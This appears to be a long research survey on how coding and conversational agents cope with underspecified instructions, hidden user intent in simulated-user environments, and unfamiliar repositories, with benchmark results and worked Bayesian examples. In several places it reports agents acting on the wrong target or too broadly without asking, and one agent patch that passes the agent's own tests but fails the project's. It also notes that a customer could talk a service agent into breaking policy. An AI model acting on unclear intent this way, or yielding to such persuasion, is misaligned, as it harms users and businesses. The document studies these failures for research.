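Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Across these combinations, 15.5% to 36.8% of runs were safe successes. Agents acted on a wrong target in 13.1% to 31.8% of runs, acted too broadly in 24.9% to 44.4%, and made at least one of these errors in 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs where the agent acted.

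Results depended by far the most on how precisely the instruction identified the target. At the most precise level, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. At the least precise level, where the target might be described only as "the old one", 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Unclear intent did less harm, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

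Missing targets can't explain all of these errors. Even with the most precise targets, agents acted too broadly in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. That average includes instructions with unclear intent, so it doesn't measure performance on complete instructions.

Possible damage had almost no effect on how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones. By the value-of-information rule, they should have asked more often when a mistake would do more damage.

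The agents asked questions mostly because they couldn't identify the target. An agent that sees three old branches can easily tell that it needs to ask which one is meant. Both the model and the harness affected how often agents asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 11% in OpenCode.

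Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked could avoid an error but could not go on to complete the task safely. The agents also ran without the confirmation steps that many companies require. The rates are for small or inexpensive models working without supervision, so we can't infer from them how often the strongest current models would make the same mistakes.

### Can newer models fill the gaps?

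Two results give some support to the objection that better models will know what people usually mean. Sonnet 4.5 did well on the shortened SWE-bench Pro tasks without asking questions, and Qwen 3 Coder solved a summarized issue about two-digit years in *Ambig-SWE* by recalling technical standards. But public benchmarks use public code, so a model may have seen the actual fix in training.

Prior knowledge also has a limit, however good the model is. In the sorting example, a model that knows exactly how often users want each order will still be wrong 30% of the time if it neither asks nor looks for further evidence. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) similarly finds in experiments that the loss from underspecified prompts is hard to reduce without drawing on what the user knows.

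Tests of newer models give the objection little support. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. The success rate was 76.5% with complete instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 19.4% when information about inputs or other context was missing. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest on average when information was missing or ambiguous, so a model that carries out complete instructions well may still be poor at filling gaps.

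When the instructions left out constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 77.5% of runs but broke a rule in every run they completed. This reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because the grader enforced rules that nobody had told them. General knowledge might have led them to avoid a file of passwords, but not every source the task forbade. They also had little reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every question the agents asked had restored the complete instructions, success would have risen by 24 points for missing goals but only 3 points for missing constraints.

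*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case more favourable to the agent, in which the project contained evidence of every unstated requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on its first submission still fell from 64.1% with complete instructions to 10.9% with partial ones. The rates of seven other leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. This test is also demanding, because success required meeting all five of a task's requirements and the partial instructions stated at most two.

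All these researchers chose omissions that would cause trouble, so a typical user's omissions may be easier to fill. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project. The rest had to come from the user or from a good guess. These figures don't measure how often current models fill such gaps correctly.

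Models that can't fill a gap can ask the user, but even recent ones seldom do. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of the tasks that involved finding information. Of the 609 questions all the models asked across the benchmark, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% about one the user had already stated.

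In one *EA-Bench* (2026) case, GPT-5.5 had to buy camping equipment, and the right number of sleeping pads depended on whether to count some that a friend had conditionally promised. Without asking, it decided not to count them, ordered four and failed the check, although it passed when it had the full information. Its reply mentioned the decision. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle missing information, separates agents that state their assumptions from those that treat them as fact. Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to correct a mistake, but a grader that looks only at the final order gives no credit for it.

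## Simulated users with hidden intent

In most of the experiments with shortened instructions, the agent had to recover details that researchers had deleted. Other training environments simulate a user with a goal or preference the agent can't see. This hidden goal or preference is the closest match in agentic RL to the cheetah's hidden target speed. The training software chooses it before the conversation begins, keeps it fixed until the end, and scores the agent by it.

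Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, describe such a conversation as a POMDP in which

$$(o_1, c) \sim \mu_1, \qquad r_t = r(o_t, a_t, c).$$

The environment draws an opening instruction $o_1$ and some hidden information $c$ from the distribution $\mu_1$. At turn $t$, the agent sees the conversation so far, $o_t$, and writes a message, $a_t$. The reward $r_t$ depends on $c$, which stays the same throughout the conversation. If $c$ identified an MDP, it would be the hidden state that Beck and colleagues describe for meta-RL.

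The main difference from classic meta-RL is that the agent normally learns the user's intent from the user's replies instead of from its reward, much like the robot in an assistance game. It can also ask, and may learn from one question what a classic meta-RL agent would have to find out by trying several options.

### One conversation, round by round

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to adapt to people who don't say how they want to be treated. Its environment has 128 training personas, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the person and is given the hidden preference and a list of responses that would make the person open up or withdraw. The agent gets the persona and the opening line, but not the preference or the list. After at most eight rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 also scores the conversation from 0 to 1.

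One persona is Yining Luo, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She speaks in short, cautious sentences and opens by saying that she feels worn out and that "someone is always measuring me against somebody else". Her hidden preference is for someone to listen without giving advice.

The researchers don't calculate what the agent should believe, but we can do so with some made-up probabilities. Suppose the agent considers only two preferences, listening and practical advice, and the persona and opening line make listening 60% likely. In the first round, the agent suggests a weekly work plan, and Yining replies, "Maybe." If she wanted someone to listen, she would give such a short reply 80% of the time. If she wanted advice, she would still do so 50% of the time, because she is always brief. The probability that she wants someone to listen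 rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.71.$$

In the second round, the agent drops the plan and acknowledges how hard she has been trying. She responds with several sentences about losing confidence. If this reply has a probability of 70% when she wants someone to listen and 20% when she wants advice, the agent's belief that she wants someone to listen rises from 71% to 89%.

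The persona helps the agent interpret the evidence, although it isn't the hidden variable. A talkative person who wanted advice might reply "Maybe" to a useful suggestion only 10% of the time. The same short reply from a talkative person would therefore have raised the probability that they wanted to be listened to from 0.60 to 0.92.

The agent could instead have first asked whether she wanted suggestions or just wanted to talk. If she would answer correctly 90% of the time, the answer "just talk" would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.93, which is more than the two rounds of trial and error achieved. Asking would also have avoided the unwelcome work plan. The judge considers the whole conversation, so mistakes the agent makes while exploring count against it. However, the simulated user reveals its preference only implicitly, and Yining's description says she rarely states her needs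 directly, so she might answer the question with another hint.

Yining's preference may be easier to infer in the real environment than in this example, because her scenario mentions that she wants space to talk instead of another list of things to do better. The agent apparently reads this scenario, since the paper lists only the preference and the response list as hidden. If so, a high score with Yining shows that the agent can follow a description, but not necessarily that it can infer a preference from her replies.

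The training algorithm, PB-GRPO, is a variant of GRPO. GRPO compares attempts much as Luo and colleagues' algorithm does and rescales the differences by the spread of scores in each group. PB-GRPO estimates the spread from all personas with the same hidden preference, which makes the estimate less noisy. The trained agent scored above 0.70 in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO and 39% for a method that pools the scores of all personas. PB-GRPO also did best on 100 personas held out of training. No human checked the judge's scores.

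### What other environments hide

In Zhou and colleagues' ColBench environment, the hidden variable is the goal. In its programming task, the user wants a Python function of up to 50 lines, but the agent receives only a general description, the function's name and its inputs. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask about details such as special cases. The simulated user answers from reference code that the agent can't see. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the reward is 1 or 0. In a second task, the agent drafts a web page, and the user describes how it differs from a hidden reference page. This task is more like classic meta-RL, because each draft is an attempt that provides evidence about the target.

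Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.9% of the programming tasks when it had to answer immediately and 22.4% when it could talk to the user first. Training it to ask better questions is difficult because questions earn no reward and the final score doesn't show which messages helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a critic, to score each message. The critic is given the reference code, so it can score a question by whether it concerns a detail that matters. The agent trained with this critic solved 40.4% of the tasks, as many as GPT-4o. When the critic wasn't given the reference code, the agent solved 31.2%.

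Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, approach the same problem by simulating the rest of the conversation. They define the value of a reply $m$ as

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[ R^*(h, m, f \mid g) \big],$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $g$ is the user's hidden goal. $R^*$ scores the complete conversation for task success, length and engagement.

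In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also puts everything in lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about the details. On this turn alone, both replies earn 0 for task success because neither contains correct code. Once the reward includes two more simulated turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to a correct program.

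The hidden variable in *CollabLLM* is again the goal, which may be a coding problem, a maths problem or an article that the user wants to write. Training raised the pass rate on the coding problems from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on the maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to be proactive gave 11.0% and 12.5%. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%, so some of the improvement came from asking more often in general.

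*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) turns existing tasks into conversations by rewriting precise prompts as vague ones. Its environment, UserVille, shortens the average software issue from 194 words to 11. As in *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user answers the agent's questions from the original prompt. The reward falls by 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and by 0.5 for each question that would require the user to do extra work.

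Each simulated user in UserVille also has one of 20 preferences for how the agent should communicate, such as asking only multiple-choice questions or asking none at all. The agent is probably told this preference, although the user's goal is partly hidden. Early in one training run, the agent wrote almost all its questions in the data format JSON for a user who wanted this, which it is unlikely to have done without being told.

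Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a project that need changing. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how many of the right functions it found and how many of its choices were right. With vague prompts, training on task success plus additional rewards raised the score from 38.6 to 56.3. Training on task success alone raised it to 56.8, so the additional rewards did not help the agent find functions. The share of conversations that required little effort from the user rose from 44% to 76% with the additional rewards, but was 42% without them. The agent trained with the additional rewards asked questions about every vague software task and few about precise ones.

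*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects eight environments, called gyms. In TravelGym, which adapts the same group's earlier benchmark UserBench, the user wants to book a trip, and the agent has to discover the user's travel preferences before recommending an option. In TelepathyGym, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to discover what the user is thinking of, so the hidden variable is a fact about the user. In FunctionGym, the "user" is a simple program that applies a secret rule to any four numbers the agent chooses. The agent must work out the rule and apply it to a test case, which is closer to inferring hidden dynamics than to understanding a person.

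IntentionGym hides from the agent part of the grading rule, a list of details the designers considered important. The agent receives a vague request and earns points for asking about details on the list, and a separate model checks whether each question concerns one of them. The model that plays the user hasn't seen the list and makes up its answers, so despite the name, the user has no fixed preference for the agent to discover.

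Qian and colleagues also found that training has to reward questions that help only later. When each turn received only its own reward, training quickly collapsed, because useful questions often earned no reward. They got better results when they gave every turn in a conversation the same credit and counted early progress more heavily in the conversation's total score.

A model can also learn to ask about preferences without reinforcement learning. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete description of someone's taste in films. They remove one piece at a time, beginning with the most specific, and use a large model to write a question that would recover each piece. A smaller model then learns to ask these questions in reverse order, so it asks about genres before directors.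 It is trained to complete the description, whether or not an answer would change which film the agent recommends.

### Hidden requests and stated policies

In some environments, the agent has to serve the user while following someone else's rules. *tau-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. The agent receives the company's policy before the conversation begins, but not the customer's goal, which only the simulated customer has. The agent can use tools to look up and change records, and at the end a program checks whether it made the right changes.

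The customer's request is a hidden goal, and the policy is a stated part of what makes an outcome correct. The customer's order history is part of the starting state, and the agent can look it up. The agent should interpret the customer's statements differently depending on what they are about. Suppose the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. If a customer asks for a refund, the agent learns something about the goal. But if the customer adds that the company always makes exceptions for regular shoppers, the agent shouldn't change its belief about the policy, which it has already read. An agent that treats everything the customer says as evidence about what it should do could be talked into breaking the policy.

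In a successor, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer can also act on the environment. In a technical support task, for instance, only the customer can check the settings on their phone. Even if the agent knows exactly what the customer wants, it must still ask about their situation.

Results on these benchmarks depend on more than how well an agent infers the request. Qian and colleagues adapted *tau-bench* to their own tool interface and kept its tasks and scoring, but even leading models did much worse than on the original. GPT-4o completed 3% of the tasks, while the smaller GPT-4o mini completed 21%. The weaker model is unlikely to be so much better at understanding customers, so the difference probably reflects how each model handled the interface.

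| Environment | What the agent is told | What is hidden | Kind of hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB-GRPO | Persona and opening line | How the person wants the agent to respond | Preference over ways of helping |
| ColBench | General description of a function or web page | The details | Goal |
| CollabLLM | The user's messages | The complete problem or intended article | Goal |
| UserVille | Vague prompt and, apparently, how to communicate | The precise prompt | Goal |
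| TravelGym | Request for help with a trip | Travel preferences | Preference over ways of meeting the request |
| TelepathyGym | A general category | What the user is thinking of | Fact about the user |
| tau-bench | Company policy | The customer's request | Goal |
| τ²-bench, technical support | Company policy | The request and the state of the customer's device | Goal and fact about the user's situation |

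### Inferring intent or learning the simulator's habits

An agent that does well in these environments may have learned to infer what people want, or it may only have learned how one simulator behaves. In Bayesian terms, the agent learns how likely the simulator is to give each reply under each hidden preference. If real people reply differently, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions about what they want.

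*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated user who accepts an answer that breaks a condition the user stated earlier. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that its answer is right and that users accept right answers 95% of the time. If users accept only 10% of wrong answers, acceptance raises the agent's confidence to 96%. If they politely accept 80% of wrong answers, its confidence rises only to 73%. An agent trained with one kind of user will therefore give too much or too little weight to acceptance by the other kind.

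They address this by telling the simulator what each reply should do, such as supply information or correct a mistake, and letting it choose the words. A simulator trained this way performed the intended action in 87% of its replies. GPT-4o did so in 77% with the same instructions and 51% without them. The method makes a simulator easier to control, but someone still has to decide how often simulated users should correct mistakes.

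*EAU* (2026) notes that a language model simulating a user may also reveal information it was supposed to hide, or invent an answer that its task description doesn't support. A leak lets the agent succeed without asking a good question, and an invented answer may contradict the grading rule. *EAU* therefore sometimes replaces the language model with a rule-based user, which reveals each fact only under set conditions. The rules are more reliable, but the language model converses more naturally. The training system can change the mixture of the two as the agent learns.

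Another danger is that the simulator's personas all behave in much the same way. If simulated users who want advice give the same replies as those who want someone to listen, the agent can't tell them apart. If each preference always comes with its own telltale phrase, the agent can learn to spot the phrase instead of working out what the user wants. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes models trained as assistants as too cooperative and too uniform to represent real users well.

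To find out how much this matters, they searched for simulated users who are difficult but have the same goal. A planning model decides what the user does in each turn, such as revealing a detail late or pressing the agent about an unresolved problem. An automatic search then rewrites the planner's instructions to make the agent fail more often. Other models check that the user gives all the necessary information and behaves plausibly, and the researchers exclude conversations that fail.

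On the retail tasks in *tau-bench*, replacing the standard user with the difficult one lowered the success rate from 55% to 27% for Kimi K2.6 and from 59% to 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The drops were smaller on the airline tasks, from 41% to 35% for Kimi and from 38% to 29% for Gemini. Because the goals were unchanged, the standard users must have made the retail requests easier to handle. But the search targeted a near-worst case for each agent and task, so these rates don't show how agents would do with typical difficult customers.

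Some evidence suggests that agents learn more than the habits of one simulator. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5 nano as the user and tested it with four other models. Its score for finding functions stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but all five models came from OpenAI and may have similar habits. Qian and colleagues trained their agents with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested them with GPT-4o, and the agents still improved. They generally improved more when GPT-4o was the user in both training and testing. Qian and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent adapting to how GPT-4o interacts.

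Qian and colleagues trained on five of their gyms and kept the other three for a harder test of whether the skill carries over to a different kind of hidden variable. On TravelGym, one of the training gyms, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. On TelepathyGym, one of the test gyms, it guessed correctly in 25 of 41 tasks, up from 20 before training. Its scores on the other two test gyms barely changed. Training therefore improved the skills the agent had practised much more than any general ability to discover what users have in mind.

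Training simulators on real conversations can make them more realistic. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before each reply, their simulator writes a private thought about the assistant's last answer and rates that answer from 1 to 5. They measured how closely the simulators' language matched that of real users, with 1 as a perfect match. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.51 when prompted to act as a user and 0.85 after training. Without this training, larger models were not more realistic, and the prompted 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.59.

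A simulator that writes like a real user doesn't necessarily react like one. On a measure of whether simulators criticize the assistant when real users would, the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 70 out of 100 and its prompted counterpart 72. Prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 79, but it may have had an advantage because the same model labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulators. Still, Naous and colleagues report that their trained simulators produced better assistants than prompted ones.

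Their simulator's ratings can also serve as the assistant's reward, which cuts the compute needed for training by more than half. But one model then supplies both the evidence about what the user wants and the score for satisfying it. If that model misjudges people, its replies and rewards may be consistent with each other but wrong. *PB-GRPO* has the same weakness, since Claude Sonnet 4 plays both the user and the judge.

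Tests with real people have had mixed results. When people replaced GPT-4o as the user in TelepathyGym, the success rate of Qian and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 61% to 78%. The simulated user could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people volunteered hints. The agent could evidently use these richer replies, but the hints also made the task easier.

Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers use three models in a total of 300 sessions. The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions and received a higher average rating than the untrained one (3.75 against 3.45), but it solved almost the same share of problems (71% against 70%). In UserVille, the user speaks only when the agent asks a question, whereas the programmers could also point out mistakes and make further requests, so the agent had less need to ask. The programmers complained that the trained model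 sometimes kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

In the *CollabLLM* study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The participants began with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and one praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". When users start this way, the agent helps to create their preferences by asking about them. The cheetah's target speed and Yining's wish for someone to listen, by contrast, exist before the agent acts and don't change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes user modelling as tracking how preferences and intentions evolve during a conversation. An agent trained only with simulated users whose preferences are fixed has no reason to learn to check whether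 an earlier answer is still true.

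## Unknown repository and environment state

A precise bug report might state which command crashes, on what input, and what should happen instead. An agent that has never seen the repository still doesn't know where the fault is, what conventions the project follows, or how its build and test tools behave.

### Hidden state or hidden task

Finding these things out could count as task inference, as in meta-RL, or as ordinary partial observability, like looking for lost keys. The mathematics allows both descriptions. Let $c$ be the original contents of the repository and $e_t$ the edits the agent has made by step $t$. We can put $c$ in the state, which gives a single MDP with states $s_t = (c, e_t)$ and a starting-state distribution $P_0$ that draws $c$. Or we can make $c$ the task identity, so that each repository has its own MDP, $\mathcal{M}^c$, with states $s_t = e_t$. Either way, after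 reading instruction $x$ and making observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$, the agent should believe

$$p(c \mid x, h_t) \propto p(c \mid x) \prod_{k=1}^{t} p(o_k \mid c, e_k, a_{k-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions. The beliefs and the rewards are the same under both descriptions, so the best policy is the same too.

The two descriptions can differ only when a trial has several episodes, because an environment normally draws a new starting state for each episode but keeps the same task identity. Jiang and colleagues instead begin every attempt at a task from the same starting state, so that state acts as a task identity. The usual coding agent has only one attempt, so the two descriptions are equivalent in its case.

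### What to achieve and how to achieve it

A more useful question is whether a discovery changes what the agent should achieve or only how to achieve it. We can answer it by imagining that we tell the user about the discovery. If they would reword their request, the discovery was about the goal; otherwise it was about means. The hidden production rules in XLand 2.0 are about means, since learning how to make a black cube doesn't change the goal of holding one.

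The same kind of discovery can fall on either side:

| Discovery | Changes only how | Changes what |
|---|---|---|
| A failing test | Its error message names the faulty function | It expects a warning, where the report asked only for no crash |
| A style guide | It gives the naming pattern for new functions | It requires documentation for every new option, and the maintainers reject patches without it |
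| A deprecated interface | The function the agent meant to call has a replacement | The function the user wants repaired is due for removal in the next release |
| An undocumented rate limit | The agent has to spread its requests out | The user's deadline is impossible |

Suppose a report needs data from 600 requests, and the agent discovers that the server's rate limit is 10 requests a minute. If the user wants the report by tomorrow, the agent can wait an hour. If the user wants it in ten minutes, they have to choose between a late report and an incomplete one, and the agent cannot learn from the server which they prefer.

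Conventions are the hardest case because whether they belong to the goal depends on who judges the result. A maintainer may reject a badly named function even if it passes every test. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) studied files in which developers write instructions for agents working on their project. Agents generally followed the instructions, for example by running more tests and using the project's own tools. But they took as many steps with the files as without them to reach the first file that the developers had changed in their own fix. The files evidently conveyed requirements better than they helped agents find the relevant code.

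The distinction matters because an agent can check its beliefs about how to reach the goal. If it thinks the fault is in one function, it can change that function and see whether the crash goes away. But if it has misunderstood the goal, it will write a test for the wrong behaviour, and passing that test won't reveal the mistake.

### Following one bug

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent fixed a bug in Django, a Python web framework. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django generates a method that returns a readable label. The method is named `get_FOO_display()`, with the field's name in place of FOO. According to the bug report, Django was overwriting developers' own methods of that name.

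The agent listed the project's files and searched the database models folder for names matching `get_.*_display`, which returned two files. The repositories in *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) average 759 files of non-test code. If a fault is equally likely to be in any file of a repository that size, its location has 9.6 bits of uncertainty, and a search that leaves two candidates reduces this to 1 bit. Identifying the file from pass-or-fail answers alone would take at least ten of them. However, the search rules out the other files only if the faulty code contains the name in the report.

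Next, the agent read the lines around the match in the first file and saw that Django installs its own method without checking whether the class already has one. This explains the reported behavior and makes it much less likely that Django computes the wrong label. The agent then looked briefly at the second file, which holds the code behind the generated method, and decided to add the missing check.

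To reproduce the fault, an agent could define a small class with its own display method and call that method. If it returns Django's label, the fault is in this version of Django and not in the reporter's own project. If it returns the developer's text, the agent should doubt its reading of the report. Rerunning the example after the edit would check that the change was made in the right place. The project's existing tests would check that the edit hasn't broken the behaviour they cover, such as the labels of ordinary fields.

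An agent can reproduce a bug without finding its cause. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared how three agents handled a bug that made SymPy, a mathematics library, give a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. All three reproduced it. One suspected that the code was wrongly using integer division, and fixed it. The other two blamed the handling of symbols and made changes that caused new errors, which they then tried to patch. One of these two eventually produced a patch that gave the expected output in the agent's own test cases but failed the project's test for division.

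### The cost of looking

In a bandit, the agent can only get information by pulling an arm, and every pull counts towards its score. In the eleven-arm problem of Wang and colleagues, the agent had to give up immediate reward to pull the informative arm. A coding agent's reward, by contrast, depends only on the patch it submits, so it can open ten irrelevant files, or try an edit and undo it, and still get full marks. Exploring this way uses up steps and computing time, and it is harmless only because the agent works on an isolated copy. Running a script that sends real emails could still do harm.

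Chen and colleagues made agents search harder by renaming the files, classes and functions in a repository, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code, without changing what the program does. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. With these changes, the agent took 217 actions on the Django bug instead of 37, and submitted the same patch. For the two models whose actions the researchers categorized, more than 80% of the extra actions on SWE-bench Verified were navigating, searching, reading and running code to see what it does.

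The experiment also shows that agents often already know something about the task. When the researchers gave models parts of an issue's text and no access to the code, the models recalled unstated details of the task or its fix in more than 65% of cases. Results on public benchmarks therefore overstate how well agents cope with a repository they have never seen.

Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models when the repositories were altered. The step limit is unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 20 actions out of a possible 250 on the altered repositories, and its success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 actions, and its success rate fell only from 72.8% to 66.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more compensate better for unfamiliarity with a repository, although the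 models also differ in other ways.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 tasks newer than the model (17.27%) both with and without the changes, and took 8% more actions with them. The researchers take this as evidence that altered repositories aren't harder in themselves. The evidence is fairly weak because the model solved so few tasks.

### Locating the fault and repairing it

Agents that fail to fix an ordinary bug have usually still found the right file. Majgaonkar and colleagues examined runs from three agents of 2024 and 2025 on two sets of GitHub issues. Between 59% and 81% of the failed patches changed every file the developers had changed, compared with 92% to 97% of the successful ones. Finding the exact function mattered less. Only 21% to 34% of successful patches changed every function the developers had changed, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place. According to *SLR-Eval*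 (2026), the best agents solved 97% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, so finding the right code and fixing it are now largely solved for familiar projects.

Results differ on larger tasks. In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to implement 100 design proposals for systems such as Kubernetes and Python itself. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' own changes touched 65 files on average. Agents spent 60% of their turns locating code before they completed a first solution, and 44% during later repairs. The best agents completed only 14% of the tasks. The researchers attribute about a third of the failures to locating code and a little over a quarter to editing it.

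These shares depend on the definition of a location failure. Almost all location failures in *LoLBench* were solutions that reached some of the right files but missed others. *Pairing Matters* (2026) would class such a patch as a wrong or incomplete fix, because it counts the location as found if the patch changes at least one file that the developers changed. With 65 files to find, the same run can be a location failure under one definition but not the other.

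Giving agents the missing information is a more direct test. Peng and colleagues gave them a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution. Success rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. The improvement can't be attributed only to knowing which files to change, because the interface description also settles design questions. Even with this information, each agent failed on about two thirds or more of the tasks.

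In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang and colleagues tested search separately from repair by asking agents to name the five regions of code most relevant to an issue without fixing it. They compared the answers mainly with code that several successful runs had read. General coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code found 64% to 68% of the relevant files but only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines.

The low figure for lines overstates the problem, because many of the missing lines can't have been essential. On a sample of 150 issues, the researchers gave a separate repair agent only the selected regions. It solved 48% of the issues with Claude Code's selection and 60% with the full set of relevant regions. The 12-point difference is a rough estimate of the possible gain from better search in this setting.

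Some clues help only in combination. When the researchers revealed different fractions of the relevant code regions, success on the easier issues stayed low with up to half of the regions revealed, then jumped between half and three quarters. Irrelevant code did little harm once the agent had enough of the relevant code. An agent that is unsure whether to open another file should therefore usually open it.

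Other studies examine when a run goes wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted agents from intermediate points in 47 failed runs to measure how often they could still succeed. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that further repair attempts seldom help after an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. Agents in the failed runs often had evidence against their diagnosis but didn't act on it. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

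### Training agents to search

Training can teach an agent how to search an unseen repository, though it can't put the repository's contents into the agent's weights. Bug-fixing rewards teach searching only indirectly, because a run that finds the fault but makes a small mistake in the patch scores 0, the same as a run that never finds the fault.

Training on questions about code rewards search more directly. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) trains an agent on questions rewritten from real GitHub issues. Answering them requires information from several parts of a repository, so the agent can't rely on the question alone. Monte Carlo tree search tries several continuations of a search and concentrates on those that have led to good results. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) offers a training recipe for small open models that list folders,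 search for keywords and read selected parts of files until they have enough evidence to answer. Its agent doesn't need a prebuilt index of the repository.

Another approach is to write the knowledge down. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) lists what agents need to know about a project, including which files contain which subsystems, how to run the tests, and which ways of working have led to wrong fixes before. Good guidance would turn a hidden task variable into a stated one, although the results of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* suggest that ordinary instruction files don't do this for the location of code.

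### When the environment reveals the goal

So far, the agent has mostly been looking for means. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that a request leaves out and the agent has to recover from the repository. In one task, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine reports that importing a TSV file removes leading and trailing spaces from values even when the option to trim them is off. The agent has to find the branch of the import code that handles TSV files, which is a discovery about means. It also has to realize that CSV import must not change, which narrows the goal. An agent that changed how both formats are imported could fix the reported problem and still fail the task.

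The benchmark has 163 tasks, with an average of 4.5 such unstated requirements each. Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, the average success rate was 31.5%. A language-model judge classified between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination, as failures to understand the requirements. This was the most common type of failure for most combinations.

The judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. A run with both a missed requirement and a programming error therefore counts only as a requirements failure, which makes that group larger. Zhou and colleagues also used the developers' finished patch to write the list of requirements, so some may be harder to infer from the original repository than they look in hindsight. Still, the agents' plans show a similar weakness. Claude Code's runs covered 80% of the reference points about where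 to make a change but only 42% of those about constraints and validation.

*Active-SWE* (2026) removes the bug report. In its 1,663 tasks, the agent has to find and fix several bugs in a project. It has to infer the goal from the code and its general knowledge of what counts as a bug.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent can run the original program any number of times but can't read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests compare the two programs' behaviour.

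The goal is fully stated as "do whatever this program does," but its details are hidden until the agent tries inputs. Suppose the documentation lists an option for sorting output but doesn't mention how to order equal entries. Running the program on two equal entries shows the agent what its own program should do, so the agent has learned something about the goal. The researchers compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen. Unlike asking most users, running the original program always gives an answer, and that answer can't conflict with a test that the original passes.

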